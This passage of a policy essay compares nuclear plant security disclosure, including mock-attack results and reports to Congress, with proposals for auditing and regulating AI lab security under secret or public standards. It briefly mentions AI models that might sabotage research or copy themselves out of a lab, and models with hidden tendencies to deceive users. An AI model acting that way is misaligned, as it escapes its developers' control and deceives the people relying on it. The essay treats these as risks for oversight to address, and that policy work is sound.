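The public part of the nuclear rules is still useful to critics. In June 2026 the Commission proposed a 250-page revision of its security regulations, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, criticized it the same day in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026). The group's Edwin Lyman later wrote in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026) that one change would stop the Commission from counting a deliberately caused meltdown as sabotage if the expected radiation doses to the public stayed within set limits. The Commission might describe its proposal more favorably. Lyman could object before the change took effect because the definition was in a public rule. If the Commission had made an equivalent change in the adversary documents, he would probably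 never have heard of it.

### The withdrawal and partial return of plant findings

In the early 2000s the Commission published colour-coded security results for each plant. Green meant a problem of very low significance, and white, yellow and red meant increasingly serious ones. In 2002 anyone could see online that the Vermont Yankee plant had a yellow security finding and read a short description of it.

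According to UCS's *Comments on Possible Improvements to the Level of Openness and Transparency* (2008), officials concluded while designing the system that such limited information posed no undue risk, and they reached the same conclusion when they rechecked it after the 2001 attacks.

In August 2004 the commissioners reversed that policy. Inspectors would keep assessing plant security, but the NRC would no longer publish the results (NRC, 2004). The chairman, Nils Diaz, said the commissioners had deliberated for many months. That October the NRC said terrorists could use even the colours to identify plants with weaknesses (NRC, 2004).

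UCS suspected another motive, fear of more bad publicity. The Commission was about to resume full mock attacks, and plants had done badly in earlier ones. By 1998, Lyman writes, the attackers had won at 27 of the 57 plants tested, or 47 percent, although the owners had strengthened their defences beforehand. UCS offered no direct evidence for its suspicion, and the commissioners' stated reason makes sense. A yellow mark beside a plant's name does suggest a target, but it is less useful to an attacker if the plant has already protected against the weakness. The Commission requires plants to put temporary protection in place as soon as inspectors find a problem, so extra guards would often have covered the gap by the time a colour appeared on a website.

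The withdrawal also removed a source of pressure on the plants. UCS pointed out that investors read the safety ratings, which gave owners a reason to fix problems quickly, and that owners with poor security no longer faced that scrutiny. POGO's *Public Comments on "Security Inspection and Security Performance Assessment of NRC Licensees"* (2008) gave an example from the Energy Department. Mock attackers at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, had overwhelmed the guards and reached plutonium and highly enriched uranium. The department put temporary protections in place. After a news magazine reported the failure, the department ordered better training and weapons testing at its other sites too. POGO had itself investigated the failure and has an interest in crediting publicity for the changes, but the order of events supports its point.

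In April 2006 the Commission announced that it would restore some of the information by publishing the cover letters of security inspection reports (NRC, 2006). The letters show whether inspectors found problems and whether the plant has corrected or compensated for them, but not what the problems were. They became available on 8 May (NRC, *ROP List of Security Inspection Report Cover Letters*). A public summary now also shows whether each plant's findings were green or worse, but doesn't separate white from red. For AI labs, a two-level grade like this would be a reasonable compromise once the lab had repaired the weakness.

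Plant owners have sometimes disagreed about what is sensitive. In December 2007, after the scandal over sleeping guards at Peach Bottom, the Commission publicly asked every operator the same five questions about keeping guards attentive. UCS compared the replies and found that Exelon, which ran Peach Bottom, had made all its answers public, while the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned utility, had withheld even its cover letter. Either Exelon had revealed too much or the Authority had withheld harmless material. AI companies would probably differ as widely, so a regulator should issue one guide to what they may withhold.

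### The yearly report to Congress

When the commissioners withdrew the findings in 2004, they also told their staff to prepare yearly public summaries, according to Diaz. Congress required a yearly report in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The Commission must send two committees a classified and an unclassified account of the results of each mock-attack inspection and any repairs.

The latest public version, the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, covers 2025. It includes the power plants and two sites that process weapons-usable uranium.

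| Result for 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Security inspections | 162 |
| Findings from those inspections | 64 |
| Findings above the lowest levels of significance | 2 |
| Mock attacks carried out | 33 |
| "Effective" defences | 30 |
| "Marginal" defences | 1 |
| "Ineffective" defences | 2 |
| Mock attacks cancelled | 3 |

In a marginal exercise, the attackers destroy some of the equipment in a target set, but the guards stop them from destroying all of it. In an ineffective exercise, the guards fail to carry out the plant's defence plan effectively. The 33 mock attacks took place during 18 inspections. Bad weather caused two of the three cancellations, and a lapse in government funding caused the other.

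These figures are more useful than a statement that plants are secure. For instance, 41 of the 61 findings at power plants concerned cybersecurity, which would interest anyone planning to inspect AI labs. But residents cannot tell from the report which plants lost, and POGO complained in 2008 that people mainly want to know about the plant near them.

The trend is also hard to interpret, because plants may have improved or inspectors may have checked less. Findings fell by 48 percent from 2024, while inspections fell by only 10 percent. NRC attributes the drop in findings to fewer problems in several areas, including cybersecurity, and to a change in how inspectors work. Since June 2025, they have normally checked only the minimum number of items that each procedure requires.

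The grades can also mislead. Between 2018 and 2025 the Commission recorded eight ineffective exercises, and it rated every resulting finding green. So a plant whose guards fail the most realistic test of its defences gets the same colour as a plant with a minor fault.

The Commission sends Congress a second, nonpublic document with details of each finding. NRC (2006), a letter to the Senate, said that the nonpublic part was Safeguards Information in June 2006. Twenty years later, Ho Nieh, the Commission's chairman, told Congress that nothing in the report for 2025 was classified. The nonpublic part was marked only "Official Use Only", a label for sensitive material that is neither classified nor Safeguards Information. Judging by these labels, the Commission now considers the details less dangerous than it did in 2006, but it has not made them public.

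### What a perfect record proves

A regulator of AI labs could publish similar counts, but they would be much weaker evidence because there are so few labs. Suppose every test has the same probability *p* of ending in failure, and no result affects another. The chance that *n* tests all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If that chance is below 5 percent for some value of *p*, statisticians usually treat the value as implausible. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a perfect record:

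*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Tests, all passed | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |

If a regulator tests five labs once each, five passes would be unsurprising even if such attacks succeeded four times out of ten. Even the nuclear figures are quite uncertain. Two of the 33 exercises were ineffective, or 6 percent, but by the same method the true rate could be as high as about 18 percent. The uncertainty is larger still because most of the exercises came in pairs at the same site, with the same defence plan.

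Small numbers also make it hard to hide who failed. If four labs out of five pass, the four will want their customers to know, and once they have all said so, everyone can identify the fifth. The Commission has a similar difficulty with its two uranium sites in Virginia and Tennessee. It reported three violations for the pair in 2025, so either company could subtract its own from the total to work out the other's.

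The regulator could pool several years of results. Testing five labs a year would produce 20 results in four years and 60 in twelve. But the formula assumes a constant failure rate. Over twelve years, attackers would acquire new tools and the labs would replace most of their computers, so a pass in the first year would give the public little information about security in the twelfth.

Pooling results from several years can also conceal a decline. UCS noted that the Commission had reported 10 findings from 66 mock-attack inspections over three years without breaking them down by year. That total would suggest that plants were improving if the findings fell from six to three to one, but getting worse if they rose from one to three to six. The Commission now reports the number of ineffective exercises for each year, but there are no more than two a year, so a trend would take a long time to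 show.

More tests at each lab would help if they were different enough. One team might try stolen passwords, another a bribed contractor, and a third tampered equipment. Twelve varied tests a year at each of five labs would give 60 results. These would not be fully independent, since a careless lab might fail several tests for the same reason, but they would reveal much more than five results would.

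A pass rate measures compliance, not adequacy, however many tests there are. The regulator can also make the tests easier. *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), a February paper for the commissioners, described plans for an industry-developed scoring system that would limit how many features of the design basis threat planners could combine in one exercise. King, the Commission's senior staff official, argued that this would keep exercises realistic and prevent overly complex scenarios, but acknowledged that people might think the exercises no longer tested the full threat. The Energy Department already uses something similar. Pass rates could rise under such a system even if no plant hired another guard and the public rule stayed the same.

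### A lab standard written in the open

A regulator could avoid some of these problems by keeping less of the standard secret. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues' *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is the fullest attempt to write a demanding lab standard in public. It is a preliminary draft from a nonprofit task force that includes security engineers from leading labs. SL5 is the highest of five security levels that RAND, a research organisation, proposed in 2024. The task force wants labs to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029.

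The draft begins with the type of information that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withholds. Thiergart and colleagues assume an operation comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. The attackers work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, using infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. The draft then sets out defences against them:

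- A lab keeps its most sensitive work on a network with no connection to the outside. Within that network, the model weights stay in smaller "weight enclaves", which run only code that the lab has tested and signed.
- Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so an intruder who controls the computers still cannot quickly copy a large file. At one megabit per second, for example, a one-terabyte file would take about three months.
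- Connections between sites pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data.
- Buildings follow an adapted version of the government's rules for rooms that hold classified material.
- Staff go through one of five levels of vetting, depending on their access, and critical operations on the most sensitive models need two people's approval.

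Publishing all this does little harm, partly because hardly anyone could mount the billion-dollar operation that a lab has prepared for. Many of the defences also work against people who know about them. A thief who has read about the data limit still has to wait three months. Cryptographers have followed this approach since the nineteenth century, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

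A weaker standard would be more dangerous to publish. If labs had to resist only criminal gangs, dozens of governments would learn that they could probably get past the required defenses. The standards that are riskiest to publish are therefore the ones that should worry the public most, and a regulator with a weak standard has a plausible excuse for hiding it. A reader might reasonably become suspicious if a government refused to describe its expected attacker even in the broad terms that Thiergart and colleagues use.

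The draft also describes weaknesses in current technology. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor for part of their protection, chipmakers' security plans generally don't address physical attacks, and screening outside data for hidden attacks is still unreliable against skilled opponents. Published research already covers much of this, so attackers gain little, while labs learn what to demand from their suppliers. The draft also includes a request for outside experts to help with unsolved problems, including whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government. Officials writing a classified draft could put such questions only to people with clearances.

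A government baseline could publish requirements as detailed as these and still need a classified annex for:

- intelligence about which foreign services are targeting labs, and how
- flaws in widely used equipment that the government knows about and the supplier has not yet fixed
- what a lab's monitoring looks for, and where it has placed decoys
- the scenarios for future test attacks
- some technical limits on stray electromagnetic signals, which eavesdroppers can pick up outside a building and which the government already treats as partly classified

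The annex would be much shorter than the public text, and fewer lab employees would need clearances. An engineer could build a weight enclave from the published requirements without knowing which foreign intelligence service had prompted them.

An open standard can still leave doubts about whether it is adequate. Thiergart and colleagues claim only that SL5 could "plausibly" stop the most capable attackers, and they expect to refine the standard considerably. They have not yet included measures aimed specifically at AI models that might try to sabotage research or copy themselves out of a lab. But outside engineers can read the draft and look for mistakes, so the public does not have to rely on a small panel with security clearances to notice a requirement that is too weak.

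### Thresholds that anyone can check

Export controls divide public from secret information in another way. For decades the American government has published technical limits, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a computer chip, above which a product may need a licence. Officials could still classify how they assessed the danger. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, recommends the same arrangement for the government's secret review of AI models. Developers could use a public measure of computing power or capability to see whether officials might review a model, while the detailed tests stayed secret.

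A security standard's threshold would determine which labs and models need the strongest protection. Foreign spies would learn little from it, since they already know which companies train the largest models. The greater risk is that the companies would design around it. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded certain limits, including one on how fast chips exchange data. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a version of its chip that exchanged data more slowly, and the US government rewrote the rule a year later.

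A lab could similarly train a model with slightly less computing power than the threshold and then improve it by other means. De Mooy notes that additional training that takes little computing power can change a model's capabilities without crossing a threshold, so she treats computing power as a first screen and wants officials to examine capabilities as well. A public threshold at least lets outsiders see when a company has stopped just short of it. If the threshold were secret, a company with good contacts in government might still learn where it was, and nobody else could tell that the company was avoiding it.

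### Who chooses the good news

Officials who summarize their own work for the public can mislead readers without writing anything false, by choosing which years to combine, how to define failure and which details to omit. A lab that redacts its own audit could do the same. POGO doubted the Commission's statement that security inspections had produced only five findings in 2007, because a POGO staff member had watched more than 50 mock attacks at Energy Department sites and seen significant failures at some of them. The Energy Department's tests differed from the Commission's, so the comparison is weak evidence. But the Commission had not published enough about its own tests for anyone to settle the dispute.

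The count of failed mock attacks may disappear. In his February paper, King proposed that the Commission stop calling exercises "effective" or "ineffective", and noted that the annual report to Congress would need a new format as a result. His reasons were plausible. Pauses and simulated weapons can distort an exercise, and he said the labels had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over planning. The commissioners approved the change in April, according to *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026). They also decided that, after the current three-year cycle, the Commission should switch to observing a single exercise that the plant conducts itself.

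Lyman says 5 to 10 percent of plants still fail each year, and he regards the decision as a return to what the industry proposed before 2001. Whatever effect the decision has on security, it may deprive the public of its main measure of whether the guards can stop an attack. The Commission could have removed the penalties that made plants dispute the results and still published how often the attackers won.

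The 2005 act did not prevent this, because Congress had asked for "results" without defining them. A law on AI labs could list the statistics that the regulator must publish every year:

- how many labs the standard covers, and how many exemptions the regulator has granted
- how many test attacks it carried out, and in how many the attackers reached their target
- how many serious weaknesses remain open, and how long the typical repair took
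- whether the tests or the definition of success have changed since the previous year

The last item matters because a regulator could otherwise satisfy the law by making its tests easier. When the method changes, the regulator could use both the old and new versions for a year, so that readers can see how much of any improvement comes from the new method.

De Mooy makes similar proposals for the government's review of AI models. She calls for unclassified summaries for Congress and yearly unclassified figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and what officials decided. She also says that when officials restrict a model, they should promptly disclose it and give a reason. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) points out that the order that created the review requires no unclassified summary for Congress and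 gives GAO no role.

Agencies sometimes miss reporting deadlines, so De Mooy proposes consequences. An agency that failed to report would have to notify an inspector general or Congress and keep a public log of any waivers or extensions. If it kept failing, its authority would lapse until Congress renewed it. A lapse would work well for a review of new models but not for a security standard, because labs could drop their protections if the regulator kept reporting late. Withholding part of the regulator's budget would be safer.

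An outside body could also check the summary before publication. In 2008 UCS proposed a temporary panel of people with permission to read restricted material, made up of a reporter, a congressional aide, and representatives of a public interest group, a state government and the nuclear industry. The panel would compare the public report with the secret one, then publish a letter saying whether the public version was fair and whether officials had good reasons for what they left out. Its members would be easier to find than those of a panel judging the standard itself, because they would need less technical skill. But the regulator would still write the report, and the Huawei board's grades carried more weight because that board wrote its own text.

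### When secrets should expire

Some information is dangerous only for a while. Under Executive Order 13526, an official who classifies a document must choose a date or event after which it becomes public. If the official cannot settle on an earlier date, the limit is normally ten years, or up to 25 for more sensitive material, with some exceptions. Ten years is too long for AI security, because by then the labs, their models and the attackers' methods would all have changed and nobody could use the lessons.

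Under a 2021 policy, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives a supplier 90 days to repair a flaw. If the supplier meets the deadline, the team usually waits another 30 days so that users can install the repair, and then publishes the details. A supplier cannot keep a flaw secret indefinitely by failing to repair it.

A regulator of AI labs could set a similar timetable. The period for a named weakness should begin when the last affected lab has repaired it, because the labs buy much of their equipment from the same suppliers and a flaw that one lab has fixed may remain at another. POGO wanted the Commission to publish why a plant had failed, what damage could have followed, how the plant had fixed the problem and whether other plants might share it. The regulator could reasonably publish the same details about labs once all of them had fixed the shared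 problem. To keep a slow lab from delaying publication indefinitely, the regulator could announce after a year that a serious weakness had not been fixed, without naming the lab or the flaw.

The exact assumptions about attackers should stay secret for longer. When the regulator updates the standard to assume stronger attackers, it could publish the old assumptions once inspectors have confirmed that every lab meets the new standard. Outsiders could then judge whether the old standard was reasonable.

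Congress would have to write such a timetable into the law on AI labs, because the deadlines in the executive order apply only to classified information. The details of nuclear plant findings for 2025 are not classified, so they have no automatic release date.

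## How could outsiders know that AI companies meet a secret standard?

Every figure a regulator publishes about AI labs is based on evidence collected inside a company. Outsiders who cannot read the standard therefore need to know how the regulator checked whether companies meet it. A regulator might publish the same announcement that all five labs comply whether five executives signed a form or a skilled team spent months trying to steal the labs' model weights and failed.

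### From a company's word to constant monitoring

| Method | What it can show | What a company could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | What the company is willing to sign | Anything it leaves out or has not noticed |
| Document audit | Whether written policies match the standard | Daily practice that differs from the policies |
| On-site inspection | Whether equipment and staff are as described | Computers and copies that inspectors never hear about |
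| Unannounced test attack | Whether the defences stop that team | Systems it places off limits, or a tip-off to its guards |
| Continuous monitoring | Whether protections change between visits | Activity that the sensors do not cover |

Self-reports are inexpensive, and the Pentagon relied on them for years to check how its suppliers protected sensitive unclassified information. Suppliers graded themselves against a published list of 110 requirements. The Justice Department alleged that Georgia Tech, a university that does military research, reported a score of 98 in 2020 for a computer environment that did not exist. Two former members of Georgia Tech's security team had brought the case, which the university's research arm settled for $875,000 in 2025, with no finding of liability. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime, so executives who must sign a report have a reason to check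 it, but they could still sign a false one by mistake.

A document audit catches missing or inadequate policies. It would not have caught much at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the digital certificates web browsers use to recognise genuine sites. Auditors had certified the company, but in 2011 an intruder issued more than 500 false certificates, and somebody used one to spy on the Gmail traffic of about 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. Investigators found that one weak password gave access to all the servers that issued certificates, and that the servers they examined had no antivirus software.

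Inspectors who visit an AI lab could see such things for themselves. They could interview engineers without a manager present, and ask an administrator to open the access records so that they can compare them with the staff list. But even inspectors who work at a site every day depend partly on what the company tells them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had inspectors stationed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio when workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid. The operator later admitted that employees had misled the Commission about the lid's condition, and paid $28 million.

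Model weights are also harder to account for than nuclear material. An inspector can weigh uranium and compare the result with the plant's records, and a shortfall suggests theft or error. Copying model weights leaves the original file intact, so theft creates no shortfall. An inspector can confirm that the copy in a guarded room is well protected, but cannot easily rule out a second copy on a researcher's test server.

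A test attack can find the second copy because the attackers search for whatever they can steal. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, runs long, unannounced exercises of this kind against other agencies. In early 2023 its team entered one agency through a known, unpatched flaw in a web server. The team worked for about five months before it revealed itself to the agency's defenders, who had missed much of what it did. CISA published a detailed account in 2024 without naming the agency.

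A few people inside the target usually know about such a test, so that it does not cause real damage, and one of them could warn the defenders. The earlier examples from nuclear plants and airports show how easily warnings spread. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the accounting firm KPMG cheated in the same way, obtaining secret lists of the audits that their regulator planned to inspect and improving the paperwork before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. A company can also limit a test openly, for example by excluding its main research computers because an accident there would be expensive. The regulator should publish how many tests had such exclusions.

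Continuous monitoring covers the months between visits. Suppose a lab keeps its weights in a one-terabyte file on a network with one outgoing line, limited to one megabit per second, and the regulator owns a sealed meter on that line. The line can carry at most about 324 gigabytes in 30 days, roughly a third of the file, so a month's reading proves that nobody sent the whole uncompressed file down that line. Ordinary research results use the line too, so after a few months the total would exceed the size of the file even if nobody stole anything. The regulator would then have to examine what the lab was sending. The meter also wouldn't detect a drive carried out of the building.

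These methods are more useful when a regulator uses them to check each other. The regulator could require a lab to list every place where it keeps its model weights. Inspectors would visit some of those places, and a test team would look for unlisted copies. If the team found one, the regulator would also know that it could no longer rely on the lab's reports.

### Why security regimes fail

Good methods achieve little if the regulator cannot use them. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, compared seven American systems for making organisations meet security standards, including those for nuclear, chemical and health care organisations. It identified four elements that such a system needs: an institution with enough authority, money and expertise; security requirements; a way to verify compliance; and a way to enforce it. It found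 that where one element was weak, fewer organisations complied and gaps in security were more common.

The chemical industry's experience shows how much depends on the agency that checks compliance. The Department of Homeland Security began regulating security at high-risk chemical plants in 2007. By late 2011 it had received thousands of security plans and approved none, according to a leaked internal memo. GAO estimated in 2013 that the department might need another seven to nine years to review the plans. The department then sped up considerably, but Congress let its legal authority lapse in July 2023 and inspections stopped. A secret standard could fail this way without the public noticing, because people would know the standard existed and might assume somebody was applying it.

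American hospitals and insurers must follow federal rules on protecting patients' data, but the government's checks on compliance were weak. In 2024 the health department's inspector general found that the department's audits had covered only 8 of 180 requirements. Two of the eight concerned the administration of security and none concerned physical or technical protection, so an organisation could have passed an audit with no working defence against hackers.

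Secrecy makes enforcement harder to judge. Electricity companies in the United States must meet public cybersecurity standards, but the industry's reliability body kept the names of violators secret. In early 2019 it announced a $10 million penalty for 127 violations by an unnamed company, which journalists identified as Duke Energy. The following year the federal energy regulator and the reliability body decided to stop publishing even redacted notices of cybersecurity violations, because the details could help attackers. The fines continued, but outsiders could no longer see what they were for. Mitch and colleagues include public disclosure of violations among the penalties a regulator might use against AI labs, but a regulator that may not name a lab or describe its violation cannot use that penalty.

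The RAND study sets out four approaches for AI. Under the strictest, Congress would create a new institute in the Commerce Department. A developer would register its model and assess itself, and the institute would assign it to a risk tier, approve its security plan and inspect it. The institute would also collect quarterly risk reports, protect whistleblowers and arrange for government teams to attack the lab's network. It could impose rising penalties and eventually suspend operations. Mitch and colleagues think this approach has the best chance of defending labs against foreign governments but would also burden companies the most.

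Their other approaches would be less burdensome for companies. The government could authorise only developers with good security to sell to federal agencies, but a lab could avoid the requirements by giving up those sales. An industry body could certify its members and list them in a public register, though it would have reason to keep the standard lenient to attract members. The last approach is voluntary cooperation, which resembles the help that NSPM-11 offers to willing companies. A classified standard fits the purchasing scheme best. The government already includes secret standards in purchasing for secret defence work, whereas an industry body could not write a standard based on intelligence that most of its members are not allowed to read.

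### AI Assurance Levels

An auditor's statement that a lab is secure could rest on any of the methods above. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels rate the audit rather than the company, so a lab with poor security could still receive a very thorough audit.

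At AAL-1, which the paper describes as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and draw conclusions mainly about a particular AI system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. At AAL-3, auditors would take fewer of the company's claims for granted, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any deception serious enough to change their conclusion. According to the paper, neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is yet technically and organisationally feasible.

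Auditors need more access at higher levels. This may include access to the inner workings of models, records of how the company uses its computers, minutes of internal decisions and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, a company could show the most sensitive material to a few auditors on its own premises, or let an AI system analyse the material and report only the result. The second method is attractive for classified work, but somebody would have to check that the company had not tampered with the AI system or its inputs.

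AAL-1 is too low for a classified security baseline because the audit covers only one system, and a thief could steal weights through a contractor's laptop or a careless recruitment process. AAL-2 is the lowest suitable level because the auditors examine the whole organisation. But they still assume that the company is not deliberately deceiving them, so a lab could pass while hiding a research cluster from them, perhaps because securing it would delay an important training run. Only an AAL-4 audit would rule this out. A secret baseline would ideally require AAL-4, but nobody can yet provide an audit at that level.

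Some parts of a security audit may reach a higher level of assurance sooner, because testing whether a known building has one outgoing line is easier than proving that a model has no hidden tendency to deceive its users. A regulator could also reduce the risk that a lab deceives its auditors by legally protecting employees who report hidden systems and personally penalizing executives who conceal them. Until AAL-4 is possible, a truthful public verdict would be that the lab met the standard "assuming that it disclosed all its systems". This caveat would show the public what the auditor could not establish without helping an attacker.

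Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change. If a lab moved its weights to a new data centre, for instance, the old verdict would no longer count. A regulator could keep a public register showing whether each lab's verdict was current or expired. This would reveal less than publishing why a verdict had expired, although a rival government might guess the reason from other sources.

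### Clearance, pay and permission to publish

An auditor has to read a classified requirement to check whether a lab meets it, so the auditor's staff need security clearances. An American firm that handles classified material on its own premises also needs a facility clearance, which involves a check for foreign ownership or influence. The firm can't apply for one without a sponsor, which must be a federal agency or a cleared contractor. The government would therefore decide which private firms could audit the labs, and it could quietly exclude a firm that had embarrassed it.

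The government could translate the classified requirements into an unclassified checklist that auditors without clearances could use. For example, the standard might state that a certain foreign intelligence service bribes data-centre technicians, while the checklist might require only that two people be present whenever anyone opens a server. An auditor could check that rule but, without knowing its purpose, could not notice that two technicians on the same night shift are an obvious pair to bribe. The government could instead have a small team of its own check the classified part and leave the rest to private auditors. That seems more practical while so few AI security specialists hold clearances.

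Payment also affects what auditors report. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied several hundred factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true ones were higher. The researchers randomly selected half of the factories, assigned them auditors at random, paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

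The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the payment alone mattered. Pollution readings are also easier to repeat than an attack on a network. Still, there are so few AI labs that a regulator could copy the whole arrangement cheaply. The companies could even pay for it. Nuclear operators pay most of the Commission's budget through fees, but they do not choose their inspectors.

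Auditors may lack independence for other reasons. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some outside evaluators of AI models have come under attack for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much research on AI risk. An evaluator with those ties may be tougher on a lab than one that wants the lab's business, but people who distrust the movement will discount its findings. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between a lab and an audit firm. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one Congress created for accounting firms after the Enron scandal. The accounting body publishes many of its findings, but it keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm corrects the problems within 12 months.

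Finally, the auditor must be free to publish. Brundage and colleagues observe that AI developers can now strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. They suggest giving the public a summary or redacted report, and giving the full report to the company's board and sometimes a regulator. If the standard is secret, the company would have reason to cut the published text to protect its reputation, and the government would have reason to cut it to protect its intelligence. A law could prevent either from removing the verdict, the date, the assurance level or the number of serious unfixed faults.

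### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the original FRONTIER Act, which the House referred to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal sponsor, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The revised version still relies on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private assessors licensed by the government, but no longer overrides stronger state laws.

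The July text would require two outside checks, roughly one for compliance and one for adequacy. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, with revenue above $50 million, would have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor each year to check whether they followed it. Those with at least $10 billion in spending and revenue above $5 billion would also need an IVO to judge whether the framework and protections were good enough. Few other proposals separate compliance from adequacy so clearly.

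The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires a company to report any unauthorised access to model weights and to explain in its framework how it protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering. The company writes this framework itself. The July version of the bill directed a new Under Secretary of Commerce to set minimum requirements through public rulemaking, but Hashim and colleagues say the revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company had followed its framework even if the framework was weak.

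An IVO could object to the plan, although the benchmark in the July text is odd for security. Protections are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could justify weaker security. Security baselines are normally stricter for more capable models, because those models are more attractive to thieves.

The rules on independence are fairly strong. An IVO must disclose its funding and show that it is independent of the AI industry. It may see unredacted records at any time, and must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. It loses its licence if models it has verified turn out to lack acceptable protection, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make, so it has good reason to report weaknesses in writing. The annual auditor and the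 company may have no financial interest in each other. But the company still hires both the IVO and the auditor, and may pay the auditor, so the incentive that Duflo and colleagues removed in Gujarat remains.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says that companies would have to publish a redacted version of the annual audit and send it to federal officials and to state attorneys general who ask to take part. The July text lets the Under Secretary set standards for how companies justify their redactions. The summary lists cybersecurity and national security among the permitted grounds for redacting a separate report on each new model. If those grounds also covered audits, a company could justify redacting almost everything an auditor wrote about its network. The Freedom of Information Act would be of limited help, because it exempts much of the confidential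 business information that companies give to agencies. Readers would need a guarantee that companies could not redact the auditor's conclusion about whether they met the standard.

Under the July version, GAO would report every year to two congressional committees, neither of them an intelligence committee, on the IVO market and on whether the assessors were independent of the AI industry. Those reports could show, for instance, that one company provided most of an IVO's income, but not whether any lab was secure.

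The FRONTIER Act probably could not enforce a classified requirement without a further law. The July text provides a secure way to submit sensitive information but does not require IVO staff to hold clearances, and rules made under it must normally go through public comment. The penalties are large enough, at up to $1 million a day for each violation, or $365 million over a year. The Secretary could also suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. At a lab with poor security, though, this would solve only part of the problem, because a thief could still copy the model while work on it was suspended.

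Leaving state laws in place may strengthen oversight of the public requirements. California already requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how the state carries out the law will affect AI policy elsewhere. But a state could not enforce a secret federal requirement unless the federal government shared it.

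### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organizations would do the assessments. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a full licensing regime that in effect formalizes the Trump administration's current approach.

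A regulator that can refuse to approve a model has strong leverage over a lab, because the lab earns little from a model it can't release. The regulator could enforce a classified requirement by privately telling the lab which protections to add and withholding approval until an inspector with a security clearance had seen them. The public would learn that the regulator had approved the model, but not whether security had affected the decision.

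Approval before release would come too late to prevent many thefts. A model's weights exist from the first day of training, and labs often use a model internally for months before selling it. A company might also keep its most capable model for its own research and never apply for approval. The regulator would need to approve the lab's security before training began and check it again while the model was in use.

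In September, before he introduced the bill, Schiff had called a different idea, independent monitors inside AI companies, one of the most promising suggestions (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Monitors working in the building could see how a lab handled its weights during training, which an assessor arriving just before release would have to reconstruct from records.

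### The SAFE AI Act

The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Representatives Sara Jacobs (Democrat, California), Don Beyer (Democrat, Virginia) and Celeste Maloy (Republican, Utah) published an outline in November. Jacobs promised civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models, and described the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues report that the evaluators would test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

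Of the three bills, this one could most easily accommodate a classified requirement. Its evaluators would be federal employees, who can get clearances without a sponsor outside the government, and the labs would neither choose nor pay them. They could read the threat description in a secure office on site, then check whether the lab had prepared for it. But the bill's sponsors emphasise the dangers of models, and evaluators would check the protection of weights only if the final law or the government's standards required it.

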